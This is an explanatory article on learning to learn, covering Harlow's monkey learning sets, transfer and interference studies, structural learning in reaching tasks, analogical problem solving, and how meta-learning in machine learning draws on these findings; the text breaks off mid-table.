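# Learning to learn across tasks: how people reuse earlier skills, and what meta-learning took from it

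## The claim that people learn how to learn

Learning to learn means learning new tasks faster because of experience with earlier tasks of the same kind. The psychologist Harry Harlow introduced the term in 1949, after experiments in which monkeys got faster at solving one type of puzzle. Machine learning researchers call the same idea meta-learning, and they train a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. They often cite the human ability as a reason for this approach.

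Joaquin Vanschoren (2018), in *Meta-Learning*, a survey of the machine-learning methods, begins with people. In learning a new skill, Vanschoren writes, we rarely if ever "start from scratch". The next few lines of the survey make four separate claims:

- People start from skills they learned earlier in related tasks.
- They reuse approaches that worked well before.
- They try first what experience suggests is worth trying.
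- Each skill they learn makes the next one easier, so that they need fewer examples and less trial and error.

The source given for the claims about related skills, reuse and what to try first is *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* by Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016; published in a journal in 2017), which argues that AI researchers should borrow more from human learning. The claim that each skill makes the next easier to learn has no citation, although it is by far the strongest of the four. Lake and colleagues write only that learning related tasks *can* speed up learning a new one. They also note that people are slow to learn many things taught in school, such as logarithms and derivatives.

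### A card player takes up bridge

A person who plays whist, hearts and gin rummy wants to learn bridge. Each game is a task, meaning one learning problem with its own data or feedback (the deals and how they turn out) and its own measure of success (the score). The player learned from whist to follow suit and use trumps, which bridge also requires, and so has a head start on a friend who has never played cards. Transfer is the effect of having learned one task on learning or doing another. Whist to bridge is near transfer, because the games are alike. If years of cards also made the player better at planning a household budget, that would be far transfer.

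Experience with hearts, by contrast, can hurt a new bridge player. A hearts player tries to avoid winning tricks with hearts in them, but a bridge player mostly wants to win tricks, so the old habit will lose the player points in the first few evenings. This harm is called interference. It can run forwards, from an old skill to a new one (psychologists also call this negative transfer), or backwards, as when a winter of bridge makes the player worse at hearts.

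In 1989, Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play the altered game against a computer. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that the experts still beat the novices. But deep changes to the game's structure gave the experts more trouble than they gave the novices, while changes in appearance bothered the novices more. Bilalić and colleagues object that altered bridge is a new game, at which bridge experts are not experts, so the experiment cannot show that experts are rigid in their own field. This objection does not weaken the experiment as evidence about transfer, because a test of transfer needs a new game.

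Reusing an old approach can do harm even when the approach still works. In 1942 Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring out water with jugs. One long method solved the first seven. A much shorter method also solved the sixth and seventh, but over 80% of participants failed to notice it. Only the short method could solve the next puzzle, and 64% of those who had done the whole series failed it, against 5% of a comparison group who had skipped the first five. Bilalić and colleagues found the same effect in chess. When a familiar but inferior solution was available, experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker. But the effect shrank as skill rose, so more experience in the same field seems to be part of what reduces it.

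Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, tested in the same people whether an old skill helps with a new one and whether the new one disrupts the old. Participants learned where six plants belong on a ring, once for summer and once for winter, and a fixed angle linked the two places (winter might always lie 120° clockwise of summer). After 120 trials, they spent another 120 on six new plants, then returned to the first six. For the new plants, the angle stayed the same for some people, moved by 30° for others, and moved by 180° for the rest. The closer the new angle was to the old one, the better people's first guesses about the new plants. But when they returned to the old plants, people whose angle had moved by 30° mistakenly used the new rule more often than those whose angle had moved by 180°. Simple neural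 networks on the same schedule showed the same pattern in a more extreme form. Some people applied one rule to all the plants, learned the second set faster and did worse at the retest, while others kept the two sets apart without getting this head start. An old skill may thus make a new one easier to learn, but learning the new one may disrupt the old, which Vanschoren's sentence about new skills leaves out.

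Similarity between tasks matters for larger systems too. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, gave language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) further training on eight games, including Uno, gin rummy, mahjong and three forms of poker. When a model trained on all eight together, learning one game improved its play at games with similar rules and worsened its play at games with dissimilar rules.

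### Why a learner needs a bias

Besides rules and habits, the card player brings a sense of which explanations deserve attention. Suppose that in a hand without trumps, the highest card of the suit led has taken the first four tricks. The player expects it to take the fifth. Those four tricks are also consistent with a rule under which high cards win four times and low cards win from then on, but the player would never consider it. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others before there is enough data to choose between them.

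A learner with no preference among possible outcomes could not generalise. Suppose such a learner faces three cases it has not seen, each with the answer yes or no. The answers could turn out in eight ways, and whatever the learner has already seen fits all eight equally well. For any one case, "yes" is right in four of the eight outcomes and wrong in the other four, so any way of guessing scores 50% on average across the eight. Wolpert and Schaffer proved the general result in the 1990s. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), it holds for every learner, averaged over all yes-or-no classification problems, provided that the score counts only unseen examples.

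According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), these "no free lunch" theorems show that a procedure that works from data alone must contain some inductive bias. The paper rejects some readers' stronger conclusion that no learning method can be justified. The theorems average over all possible problems, including a vast number that nobody will ever meet. Real problems share a good deal of structure, and a learner whose bias fits that structure can do far better than chance on them.

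The card player's bias came at least partly from earlier games, which is how learning to learn fits in. Earlier tasks can supply the preferences that make a few examples enough for a new one. But a learner also needs some prior leaning about which tasks resemble each other, and earlier tasks cannot supply that. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls this leaning a meta-inductive bias and holds that neither experience nor evolution can teach it. A few lines after the opening passage, Vanschoren concedes the practical point that earlier experience will not help when a new task is random noise or has nothing in common with the old ones. The claim that every skill makes the next one easier is therefore too strong if taken literally. It may be true within families of tasks that share structure, but how wide those families are for people has to be found by experiment.

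### Two loops

Meta-learning has a fast inner loop that learns a single task and a slow outer loop that runs over many tasks and changes how the inner loop works. For the card player, the inner loop is the month spent learning bridge. The outer loop is the years of games that have taught the player how to approach a new one, such as by asking at once what wins a trick and keeping count of the suits.

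Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) give a numerical example in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*. A biologist discovers an insect species, measures three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. The average is 14.3 cm. But suppose that the typical lengths of insect species cluster around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that members of one species vary around their own mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities using data, then lowers the prediction to about 13.8 cm. The knowledge about insects in general is the bias, and the slow loop has to acquire it. Binz and colleagues trained a neural network on one simulated species after another, adjusting its weights (the numbers that training sets) to improve its predictions of the next specimen's length. By the end, its predictions closely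 matched those of Bayes' rule. When the network was given a new species, its prediction changed with each length it processed, with no further change to its weights. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that in networks of this kind, the outer loop shapes the weights, and the inner loop then runs in the network's changing activity, even with the weights frozen.

Other systems learn each new task by adjusting their weights in the ordinary way, and the slow loop sets the starting weights or the size of the adjustments. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write the general scheme, in slightly simplified form, as

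$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}^{meta}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega),\, D_i^{val}\big), \qquad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}^{task}\big(\theta, \omega, D_i^{train}\big).$$

The right-hand formula is the fast loop. For task *i*, it finds the settings θ that minimize the error on that task's training data, given a way of learning ω that it cannot change. The left-hand formula is the slow loop. It measures the error of those settings on fresh data from the same task, adds up the errors over all *M* meta-training tasks, and picks the ω with the smallest total. Researchers then test the system on new tasks, called meta-test tasks.

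Jane Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes three nested loops of learning in people. The slowest is evolution, which works over generations and may supply such things as a basic grasp of physical objects. The second is a lifetime, in which a person learns what video games or cities are generally like. The fastest is adapting to one new video game or city. The comparison with machines is weak because people's outer loop has no written objective. Hospedales and colleagues treat an explicit outer-loop objective as a mark of modern meta-learning, and researchers write that objective down. Nobody writes one for a card player, so psychologists must infer the slow loop from its effects.

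### Transfer and multi-task learning

In transfer, one task helps with another, as when knowing whist helps someone learn bridge. In multi-task learning, a player might learn whist and hearts in the same fortnight, with practice at each helping the other. Learning to learn would appear over a longer series of games, if the player's fifteenth card game took fewer evenings to learn than an equally hard fifth. A single comparison between a whist player and a beginner cannot reveal such a trend.

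The boundaries between meta-learning, transfer learning and multi-task learning are less settled in machine learning. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish meta-learning by its outer objective, which scores earlier training by how much it helps later learning. Ordinary transfer learning trains a network on one task and reuses the result on another without such an objective. Multi-task learning also lacks one, and it usually aims at a fixed set of known tasks, whereas meta-learning aims at future tasks. Vanschoren uses "meta-learning" for any learning that draws on experience with other tasks, which includes transfer learning but not multi-task learning, because the latter does not in itself draw on *prior* experience. Lake and colleagues count transfer and multi-task learning as close relatives of learning to learn. More recently, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes transfer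 learning as meta-learning with just one base task. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but it affects how to interpret the evidence, since a finding of transfer between two tasks supports the claim that people start from related skills but is not evidence for or against the claim that learning keeps getting easier.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Laboratory experiments in which people learn a series of tasks come closest to testing whether each skill makes the next easier to learn. The experimenter sets every task and can count how many examples people need and how many errors they make. The tasks are small and mostly of one type, so faster learning on later tasks shows that people have learned to learn that type of task, but not whether this helps them with other types. Training studies are better suited to measuring that. People practise a skill for weeks, and researchers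 then compare them on other skills with a group that did not practise. However, each study follows only one or a few skills, in people who already have many.

Researchers can prove that earlier tasks help a learner, given assumptions about how the tasks are related, but they can't determine from theory whether the tasks people meet satisfy those assumptions.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, show whether a machine that has practiced many tasks can learn new ones from a few examples. Hospedales and colleagues describe meta-overfitting, in which the way of learning fits the training tasks too closely and fails on new ones. It is fairly common, especially when there are few training tasks. A high score on tasks similar to the training tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system can learn different ones, and no evidence about how people learn. Contests at new games do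 score people and machines on the same scale. But people have years of experience with other games, an objection that Lake and colleagues discuss in their paper, so the final score reflects both a player's earlier experience and how fast the player learned.

Researchers also use meta-learning to model human behaviour, and Binz and colleagues point out that this can mean two things. Some researchers study how people's learning improves over time. Others use the outer loop as a tool to build a learner, then compare the finished learner with people. If such a network makes the mistakes people make, that is some reason to think people learn in a similar way. It is hardly a reason to think they acquired that way of learning through practice on a series of tasks, since it could have evolved.

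Language models pose a related difficulty, because a model that plays a new game well after reading the rules and a few examples may be relying on what it absorbed in training. Wang and colleagues argue that tests that only prompt a model measure whether it can apply knowledge it already has and don't examine its ability to learn.

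## Laboratory experiments with series of related tasks

Harry Harlow began giving animals long series of problems partly because monkeys were expensive. Psychologists who worked with rats could afford new animals for every problem, but Harlow had a small colony of rhesus monkeys at the University of Wisconsin and reused them. In the memoir *Harry Frederick Harlow*, Sidowski and Lindsley suggest that he might have missed learning to learn if each monkey had solved only one simple problem. They add that Harlow saw a similarity to children, who also encounter problems in related series.

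### Harlow's 344 problems

Each problem used two objects that differed in features such as size, colour and shape. The experimenter placed them over two food wells in a tray, with food under one of them, and the monkey moved one object aside to look for the food. On the next trial the same object covered the food, though it might now be on the other side. After a few trials, the experimenter started a new problem with two new objects.

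In the experiment that Harlow published in 1949, monkeys worked through 344 such problems. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972), a review of this research, reports that the monkeys improved slowly on the first 8 problems and chose correctly on trial 2 52% of the time, which is about chance. On the last 112 problems they were right on trial 2 more than 90% of the time, and nearly all their learning took place between the first trial and the second. Harlow called what they had acquired a learning set, meaning a general way of solving a type of problem.

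Harlow used trial 2 as the measure because no monkey can beat chance on trial 1. The monkey has never seen either object, and a feature that went with food in one problem, such as being a cube, need not go with it in the next. The monkey learns which object covers the food from its first choice, and trial 2 is its first chance to use that information.

A simple rule makes full use of that information: stay after a win, switch after a loss. Suppose the two objects are a cube and a cylinder, and the monkey tries the cube. If it finds food, the cube is right for the rest of the problem. If it finds none, the food must be under the cylinder. In a problem of six trials, a monkey that follows the rule gets 5.5 right on average, losing only the half point that the first guess costs, whereas a monkey that always guesses gets 3. If a monkey follows the rule on a share *p* of the problems and guesses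 on the others, its expected score on trial 2 is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

A score of 52% then corresponds to using the rule on 4% of problems, and a score of 90% corresponds to using it on 80%. Real monkeys may not divide their problems so neatly, but the calculation gives a sense of how much had changed.

Medin points out that animals in these experiments usually practise moving single objects for food before the first problem, so the monkeys were not simply getting used to the equipment. Harlow's monkeys also went on to a second series, in which the food moved to the other object partway through each problem. This looks harder, but Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) note in *Going back to “basics”* that the monkeys did consistently better on it than on the first series.

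### Earlier reports

Both the idea of learning to learn and the phrase itself are older than the work of Harlow, whom psychologists often credit with the discovery. Thomas (1999), in *"Learning to learn" in the 1940s*, describes several forerunners. In 1937 Ward published an experiment in which 12 people memorised 16 lists of nonsense syllables one after another, and they needed fewer attempts for the later lists. In 1943 Robert Yerkes, the founder of an ape research station, suggested that a chimpanzee whose responses slowly improve during an experiment is probably learning to learn.

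In a 1942 comment on a paper by Margaret Mead, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the phrase "learns to learn" and drew imaginary graphs of one subject learning three similar tasks, each faster than the one before. In the encyclopedia entry *Learning to learn*, Thomas finds these graphs remarkably close to the ones Harlow later drew from real data. But Bateson doubted that anyone could run the experiments, because simple learning was already hard to study under controlled conditions and it was unclear what would count as a series of "similar" tasks.

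Harlow gave every task the same form and changed only the objects. This is why the results are so clear, but it also makes them weak evidence about tasks that have less in common, such as whist and bridge.

### What the monkeys learned

Harlow thought that monkeys arrive with bad habits and gradually drop them. A monkey may stick with a favourite object that never covers food, or prefer one side of the tray. It may confuse the object with the side it happened to be on, or leave the correct object to explore the other one. According to Harlow, the right response is available from the start, and the learning set forms as these habits fade. Medin objects that Harlow never worked the theory out in enough detail to test. Some of the habits also persist in well-trained monkeys.

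Marvin Levine, a student of Harlow's, proposed instead that monkeys try out whole strategies, such as always going left, or staying after a win and switching after a loss. The second strategy brings food every time after the first trial, while the others bring it about half the time, so ordinary reward is enough to strengthen the right strategy and weaken the rest. Levine used some of the monkeys' choices to estimate how often they used each strategy, and these estimates predicted the rest of their choices quite well.

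Frank Restle proposed a more abstract explanation, in which monkeys learn to use clues that hold in every problem and to ignore those that hold in only one, such as that a particular cube covers food. If this were right, experienced monkeys should forget particular objects. Harlow expected this too, and doubted that the monkeys could do much better than chance on the first trial of an old problem.

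Monkeys that have learned how to solve new problems can still remember old ones. When Harlow and two colleagues unintentionally repeated 90 problems after a month, young monkeys scored above chance on the first trial. Schrier and Stollnitz gave experienced monkeys six problems a day, the last of which was an earlier problem from that day with the food under the other object. The monkeys remembered the old answer so well that they were right on only 17% of first trials on that last problem.

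In Medin's theory, the monkey mostly learns what to expect, not an abstract rule. After hundreds of problems, it has found food under so many objects that it expects food under new ones as well. This expectation is the same for both objects in a new problem, so it doesn't favor either one. But it draws the monkey's attention to the objects and away from the left and right positions, and then one success or failure is enough to determine which object the monkey chooses. Medin's computer simulation of this process produced learning curves much like those of real monkeys. It also reproduced the finding that monkeys learn more from a correct first choice early in training, but more from a wrong one later.

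One way to choose between these explanations is to test how far the learning transfers. A monkey that has learned an abstract rule about wins and losses should use it at once on any problem the rule solves. Chimpanzees came close to this. After many reversals with a few pairs of objects, they were efficient on trial 2 as soon as they met new pairs. Monkeys with similar training gained much less, and practice with new pairs gave them only a partial head start on reversals. The rule is thus a better description of what chimpanzees learned than of what monkeys learned.

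Monkeys can learn the opposite rules, switching after a win and staying after a loss, which is also odd if food simply strengthens whatever choice came before it. Of the four possible rules, staying after a win is by far the hardest for them, and in a few experiments they never learned it. Medin has no clear explanation for this, though an attraction to new things may be part of it.

The training problems also have to vary. Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on just six pairs of objects, and afterwards they did no better on new problems than monkeys without this training. Riopelle and Moon later compared monkeys that saw ten new problems a day with monkeys that saw three new ones and seven familiar ones. The first group did better on a later set of completely new problems. The variety can come from changing the pairings and the correct choices, even with few objects. In another of Riopelle's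 experiments, monkeys practised 216 problems made from every pairing of only four objects, with each member of a pair sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They then did excellently with new objects straight away, perhaps because they could not succeed in training by remembering which objects were good.

A learning set for one kind of problem can also make the next one faster to form. Takemura trained three monkeys on 168 problems in which the objects differed in colour, then on problems in which they differed in form. At first the monkeys were back at chance on trial 2 of the new problems, but they formed the second learning set faster than the first. This is close to the claim that each skill makes the next one easier. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only three animals and the form problems may have been easier.

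### Comparing species

If learning sets measure how well an animal learns to learn, they might be used to rank species. In 1965 Warren published a graph ranking six species. A rhesus monkey did best, with 85% correct on trial 2 after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel reached 60% after 1,800. By 1970 Hodos had a graph of 16 species, with a child at the top (100% after 100 problems) and a tree shrew at the bottom (50% after 1,000).

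Warren gave up the idea in 1974. Monkeys and apes see colour, depth and fine detail better than most other mammals do, so a low score on a visual task might reflect poor eyesight. Experiments with rats support this. According to Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, rats that had to choose between objects were correct on only about 75% of trials 2 to 10 after 78 problems. When Slotnick and Katz used smells instead of objects, the rats improved much faster and did nearly as well as the monkeys.

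Thomas describes a cheaper version, in which he and a colleague scented ping-pong balls with food flavourings and tested only three rats. The rats were given three balls at a time, one of which smelled different from the other two. He and his colleague wanted to know whether rats could learn the general principle of picking the odd one out. The rats did not, since they were still at chance on the first trial of every new problem. But on problems 16 to 30 they were right on 87% of second trials, so they had learned how to learn each problem quickly.

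Differences in the amount of practice also complicate the comparison. Rivas-Blanco and colleagues gave a form of Harlow's task to wolves and dogs they had hand-raised in similar conditions. An animal moved on to a new pair of objects only after it got nine out of ten trials right in one session. Both species needed fewer sessions for later pairs, and by the 15th pair they rose from chance to about 75% correct within the first session. The two species did not differ. Harlow's monkeys ended with much higher scores, but they had hundreds of problems. On their 9th to 16th problems, they reached only a little over 80% by the sixth trial, so the wolves and dogs were not far behind at the same stage.

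Rivas-Blanco and colleagues then tested some of the animals on reversals. The dogs made fewer mistakes than the wolves in the first session after each reversal, but only three dogs and seven wolves remained in the comparison by the 15th.

Unlike all these animals, young children need almost no training. According to *Squirrel monkey responses to information from social demonstration and individual exploration*, pre-school children in a very similar two-choice task spontaneously stayed with their choice after a win and switched after a loss, while squirrel monkeys scored barely above chance. Children may learn such rules more easily, or they may have already played many games with things hidden under other things. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the same is true of nearly any task that adults find familiar.

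### People and hidden structure

One solution is to give adults a kind of task they have hardly ever met. Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009), in *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, asked people to reach for targets in virtual reality while a cursor showed a distorted version of their hand's position. Under a 60° rotation, for example, someone who reaches straight ahead sees the cursor move 60° to one side, and has to reach 60° to the other side to hit the target.

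One group made 800 reaches with a rotation that changed at random every eight reaches, between −90° and +90°. The rotations averaged about zero, so a person who learned only the average would have learned nothing. A second group made ordinary reaches. Both groups then reached with a constant rotation of +60°, then −60°, then +60° again.

The people who had practised with random rotations adapted faster to the first steady one. Normally, people who have just learned a +60° rotation find it harder to learn −60°, and learning −60° wipes out much of what they learned about +60°. Both kinds of interference were much smaller in the group with random practice.

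A third group met rotations of about ±60° as often as the first group, but the rest of their practice mixed rotation with stretching and slanting. When the steady rotation came, they did worse than the people who had practised with rotations alone, and their initial aim improved even more slowly than that of people with no practice. A good deal of experience with relevant examples was therefore not enough unless it came from a set of tasks whose pattern was narrow enough to find.

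The reason lies in how many numbers a person has to work out. Any distortion of this general type turns the hand's position into the cursor's position with a table of four numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{cursor} \\ y_{cursor} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{hand} \\ y_{hand} \end{pmatrix}.$$

In a rotation by an angle θ, the four numbers are tied together, with *a* = *d* = cos θ, *b* = sin θ and *c* = −sin θ. Someone who knows this can find θ from a single reach, whereas someone who doesn't has four unknowns and gets only two equations from that reach. In *Structure learning in action*, Braun, Mehring and Wolpert (2010) compare someone who knows the pattern to the operator of a machine with a hundred dials who has discovered that the dials always move together for the jobs at hand, and so can build one master dial and turn only that. They use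 the term structural learning for finding the pattern, and parametric learning for setting the master dial for a particular job. In Harlow's task, the structure is that one of the two objects always covers the food, and the parameter is which one.

Knowing the pattern also affects how people explore. In another experiment by the same group, some people practised with distortions that turned the cursor horizontally and others with distortions that turned it vertically. When the type of distortion changed without warning, both groups made corrections partly in the direction they had practised. This preference speeds up learning within a family of tasks but leads to wrong corrections outside it. Braun, Mehring and Wolpert mention a similar case in pigeons that had learned that colour predicted food. The birds adjusted quickly when new colours predicted food, but not when shape did.

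People might pick up such patterns without awareness, as they do when they adjust to new glasses. Bond and Taylor (2017), in *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible*, tested this by asking people where they were aiming. A ring of numbers surrounded the target, and before each reach participants called out the number they meant to reach for. The gap between that number and where the hand ended up measured any unintended adjustment.

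As in the earlier experiment, people who had practised with random rotations learned a new one faster, even though Bond and Taylor had excluded rotations close to the test rotation from the practice. The gain came from deliberate aiming, with little or no contribution from automatic adjustment. In a second experiment, people who had practised with a cursor that moved too far or not far enough gained no advantage in learning a rotation. So people had learned a conscious strategy specific to rotations, not just the general lesson that they should aim off target when the cursor doesn't go where they aim. This kind of learning to learn looks more like Levine's account of monkeys than Medin's.

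The same thing happens in tasks that don't involve movement. In a 1998 experiment by Halford and colleagues, people saw pairs of symbols, one for a starting state and one for an operation on it, and had to predict the resulting symbol. Those who had solved one set of problems did better on new sets with different symbols but the same structure. Such experiments support the idea that people learn to learn, but always within a family of tasks that the experimenter designed, and usually over about an hour of practice. The evidence on whether practice helps with tasks outside the family comes from longer training studies.

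### What a practised method hides

Luchins's water-jar puzzles are also a series of related tasks, but practice on them made people worse. In a typical early puzzle, three jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same steps solve several puzzles in a row.

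The next puzzle has jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20. The long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. The one after it has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25. The long method gives 42, and only 28 − 3 works. Most of the practised group overlooked the short method in both puzzles.

In both Luchins's and Harlow's series, one procedure solved problem after problem, but it stayed useful throughout only in Harlow's. Harlow's animals also learned to use the result of their last choice, so they could adapt to each new problem, whereas Luchins's participants learned a fixed sequence of steps. This suggests that a method of finding answers is safer to carry from task to task than an answer is. But bad practice can make even such a method harder to learn. In one experiment, squirrel monkeys were slower to form a learning set after 3,000 trials with objects that covered food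 only half the time.

### Lumpers and splitters

In their experiment with plants on a ring, Holton and colleagues call people who applied a single rule to all the plants "lumpers" and those who kept the two sets apart "splitters". Lumpers had a head start on the second set but did worse at the retest.

Neural networks also behaved like either lumpers or splitters, depending on how researchers set them up before training. Networks set up to build one shared internal representation for both tasks behaved like lumpers, while those set up to keep the tasks in more separate representations behaved like splitters. There may be no setup that is best for everything, because the sharing that lets one task help another also lets the second overwrite the first.

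The experiment with plants appears to conflict with the reaching experiments, in which opposite rotations interfered strongly with each other in people without special practice. With the plants, a rule 180° away from the first caused less confusion than one 30° away. One likely reason is that each set of plants had its own rule, so the plants showed which rule applied. Someone who noticed that the second rule was completely different could learn it separately. In the reaching task, the targets looked the same whichever way the cursor turned, so they gave people no cue for keeping the two rotations separate. People who had practised with many rotations didn't need to keep them separate, because they treated +60° and −60° as two values of the same variable.

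The order of practice matters too. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, had people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Success depended on how leafy a tree was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other. Some people practised with one garden and then the other, while others switched between them at random. Everyone was then tested without feedback on both gardens in mixed order. The people who had practised one garden at a time did better, although the test was more like the other group's practice. Neural networks, by contrast, learned both tasks well when the gardens were mixed, but largely forgot the first when trained on one and then the other.

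These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Holton and colleagues, whose participants also learned one task at a time and often confused the two, because the experiments tested different things. Flesch and colleagues compared two practice schedules and found that people did better with one task at a time. Holton and colleagues used only that schedule and varied how similar the tasks were. The gardens depended on different features of a tree, which makes them easy to keep apart, while the two rules about plants were of the same kind and differed only in the angle. Practising one task at a time probably helps people to be splitters if the tasks differ in a way that makes them easy to separate.

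Flesch and colleagues also found that practising one garden at a time helped most when people already tended to arrange the trees by leaves and branches. They had measured this tendency before training by asking participants to arrange pictures of the trees by similarity.

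## Training studies and the limits of transfer

Many nineteenth-century schools taught Latin and geometry partly because educators believed that hard subjects strengthen the whole mind. This theory, known as formal discipline, is the broadest form of the claim that each skill makes the next one easier. It held that the mind has a few general faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and that exercising a faculty on one kind of material strengthens it for every other kind. A pupil who learned to reason about triangles would then reason better about law or money.

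The psychologist William James, an early doubter of transfer, reported in 1890 that practice memorising *Paradise Lost* had not helped him memorise French poetry.

### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested people on one skill, trained them on a related one until they had improved a good deal, and then retested the first. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. When tested afterwards, nearly all of them had improved less on other shapes than on shapes like the ones they had practised.

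Even the trained skill seemed to consist of separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 but only 3.1 for an area of 42. Ten guesses at each size are too few to prove much, but Thorndike and Woodworth found more of these jumps in their data than chance would produce.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share elements. Addition helps with multiplication because multiplying involves adding. Someone trained to estimate the areas of rectangles may judge a triangle's area by thinking of a rectangle of about the same size, so the old knowledge becomes part of the new task. Thorndike later counted ideas of method and general principles, as well as facts and habits, among the elements tasks could share.

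Thorndike and Woodworth also acknowledged that they had measured how well people did the second task, not how fast they could learn it. Training might give no immediate gain on a new task and still help people improve at it faster. Most later training studies didn't measure learning speed either, and this omission matters a great deal for learning to learn.

Research on school subjects mostly found little transfer. In 1911 Sleight had three groups of schoolgirls spend 12 hours over six weeks memorising poetry, tables or the gist of prose passages, while a fourth group only took the same ten memory tests as the others. The trained groups ended up 5 to 10 points ahead of the fourth group on average, but the fourth group gained 52 points just from taking the tests repeatedly. Without that group for comparison, Sleight might have credited most of that gain to the training.

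In 1916 Hewins gave high school pupils practice in observing and recording plants. Compared with classmates who had no such practice, they gained about 34% on tests of biological observation and about 5% on other tests of observation. Kline found in 1909 that practice could also hinder later learning. People who had practised crossing out the letters *e* and *t* improved less at crossing out nouns, verbs and other parts of speech than people who had not.

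Thorndike later compared the gains that thousands of high school pupils made on intelligence tests over a year. Algebra, geometry and trigonometry were associated with about 3 extra points, and Latin and French with about 0.8, no more than physical training. The pupils who started with the highest scores gained the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike suggested that Latin had seemed to improve thinking because pupils who were already good thinkers tended to take it.

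### Can a principle transfer?

Charles Judd, a psychologist who thought Thorndike's view too narrow, argued that people transfer what they have learned when they understand it as a general principle. In an experiment he reported in 1908, boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Water bends light, so the target was not where it seemed to be. Half the boys had heard an explanation of this, but at first they did no better than the others, since they still had to learn to throw. When the depth was reduced to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, and the others kept making large errors.

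Judd gave no scores and did not report how many boys took part. In 1941 Hendrickson and Schroeder tried a similar experiment with 90 boys. They used an air gun because their darts bounced off the water. A control group got no explanation, a second group got a short one, and a third group also read that deeper water shifts the image further. At a depth of six inches, the groups needed an average of 9.1, 8.5 and 7.7 shots to learn where to aim. At two inches they needed 6.0, 5.4 and 4.6.

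The order fits Judd's view, though only the gap between the control group and the fully instructed group at two inches was much larger than chance would explain. Every group, including the control group, needed about three fewer shots at the second depth than at the first. Knowing the principle thus helped the boys with each task but did not clearly increase how much they carried over from one to the other.

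Thorndike's and Judd's views on transfer were closer than they sounded, because a principle can itself be an element that two tasks share. They disagreed about how readily people apply a principle to a new task that has little else in common with the old one.

### A general, a fortress and a tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) tested whether people can borrow a solution from an unrelated subject. In its puzzle, a doctor has a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on every road, so the general sends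 small groups down many roads at once.

Only 8% of students who had read no story found the solution with several rays. Of those who had read about the general and been told that the story might help, 76% did. In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak presented the story as part of a memory test, along with two irrelevant stories, and then gave the students the tumour problem. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who were not told this, 3 (20%) did.

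| Experiment | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Story, with a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Three stories to memorise, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Three stories to memorise, with a hint | 12 | 92% |

The hint did not name the story or explain how it applied. The two groups also remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling roughly 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Students without the hint therefore had the knowledge they needed, and the other group's success shows that students like them could use it. But they did not notice that it was relevant, and 12 of the 15 said using the stories had not occurred to them.

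These groups were small, but the pattern has held up. Pedone (2001) summarises the original experiments and a 1983 follow-up, in which about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% solved it with one, and roughly another 50% succeeded after a hint. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, which compares noticing an analogy to remembering to do something planned. More examples help, but only to a limited extent. In one later experiment, students compared three problems with the same kind of solution, and only about half of them then solved a fourth.

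In Harlow's experiments, every new problem came on the same tray as the last, so the monkeys could tell from the setting which earlier experience to use. Outside the laboratory, people often have to work this out for themselves, so they may not use a skill that would help with a new task.

As with the water jars, having one good method in mind also made students less likely to look for another. Those who had read the story about the general offered 1.2 other ideas on average, against 2.1 for students with no story. About 28% of the students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2% of those with the story did.

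### What makes transfer far

Transfer from the fortress to the tumour is far in one sense, since war and medicine have little in common. In other ways it is near, because the students sat in the same room and solved the second problem within the hour. In 2002 Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions for describing such differences. Six concern the context. Suppose a student has learned about probability in a statistics course:

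| Dimension | A near test | A far test |
|---|---|---|
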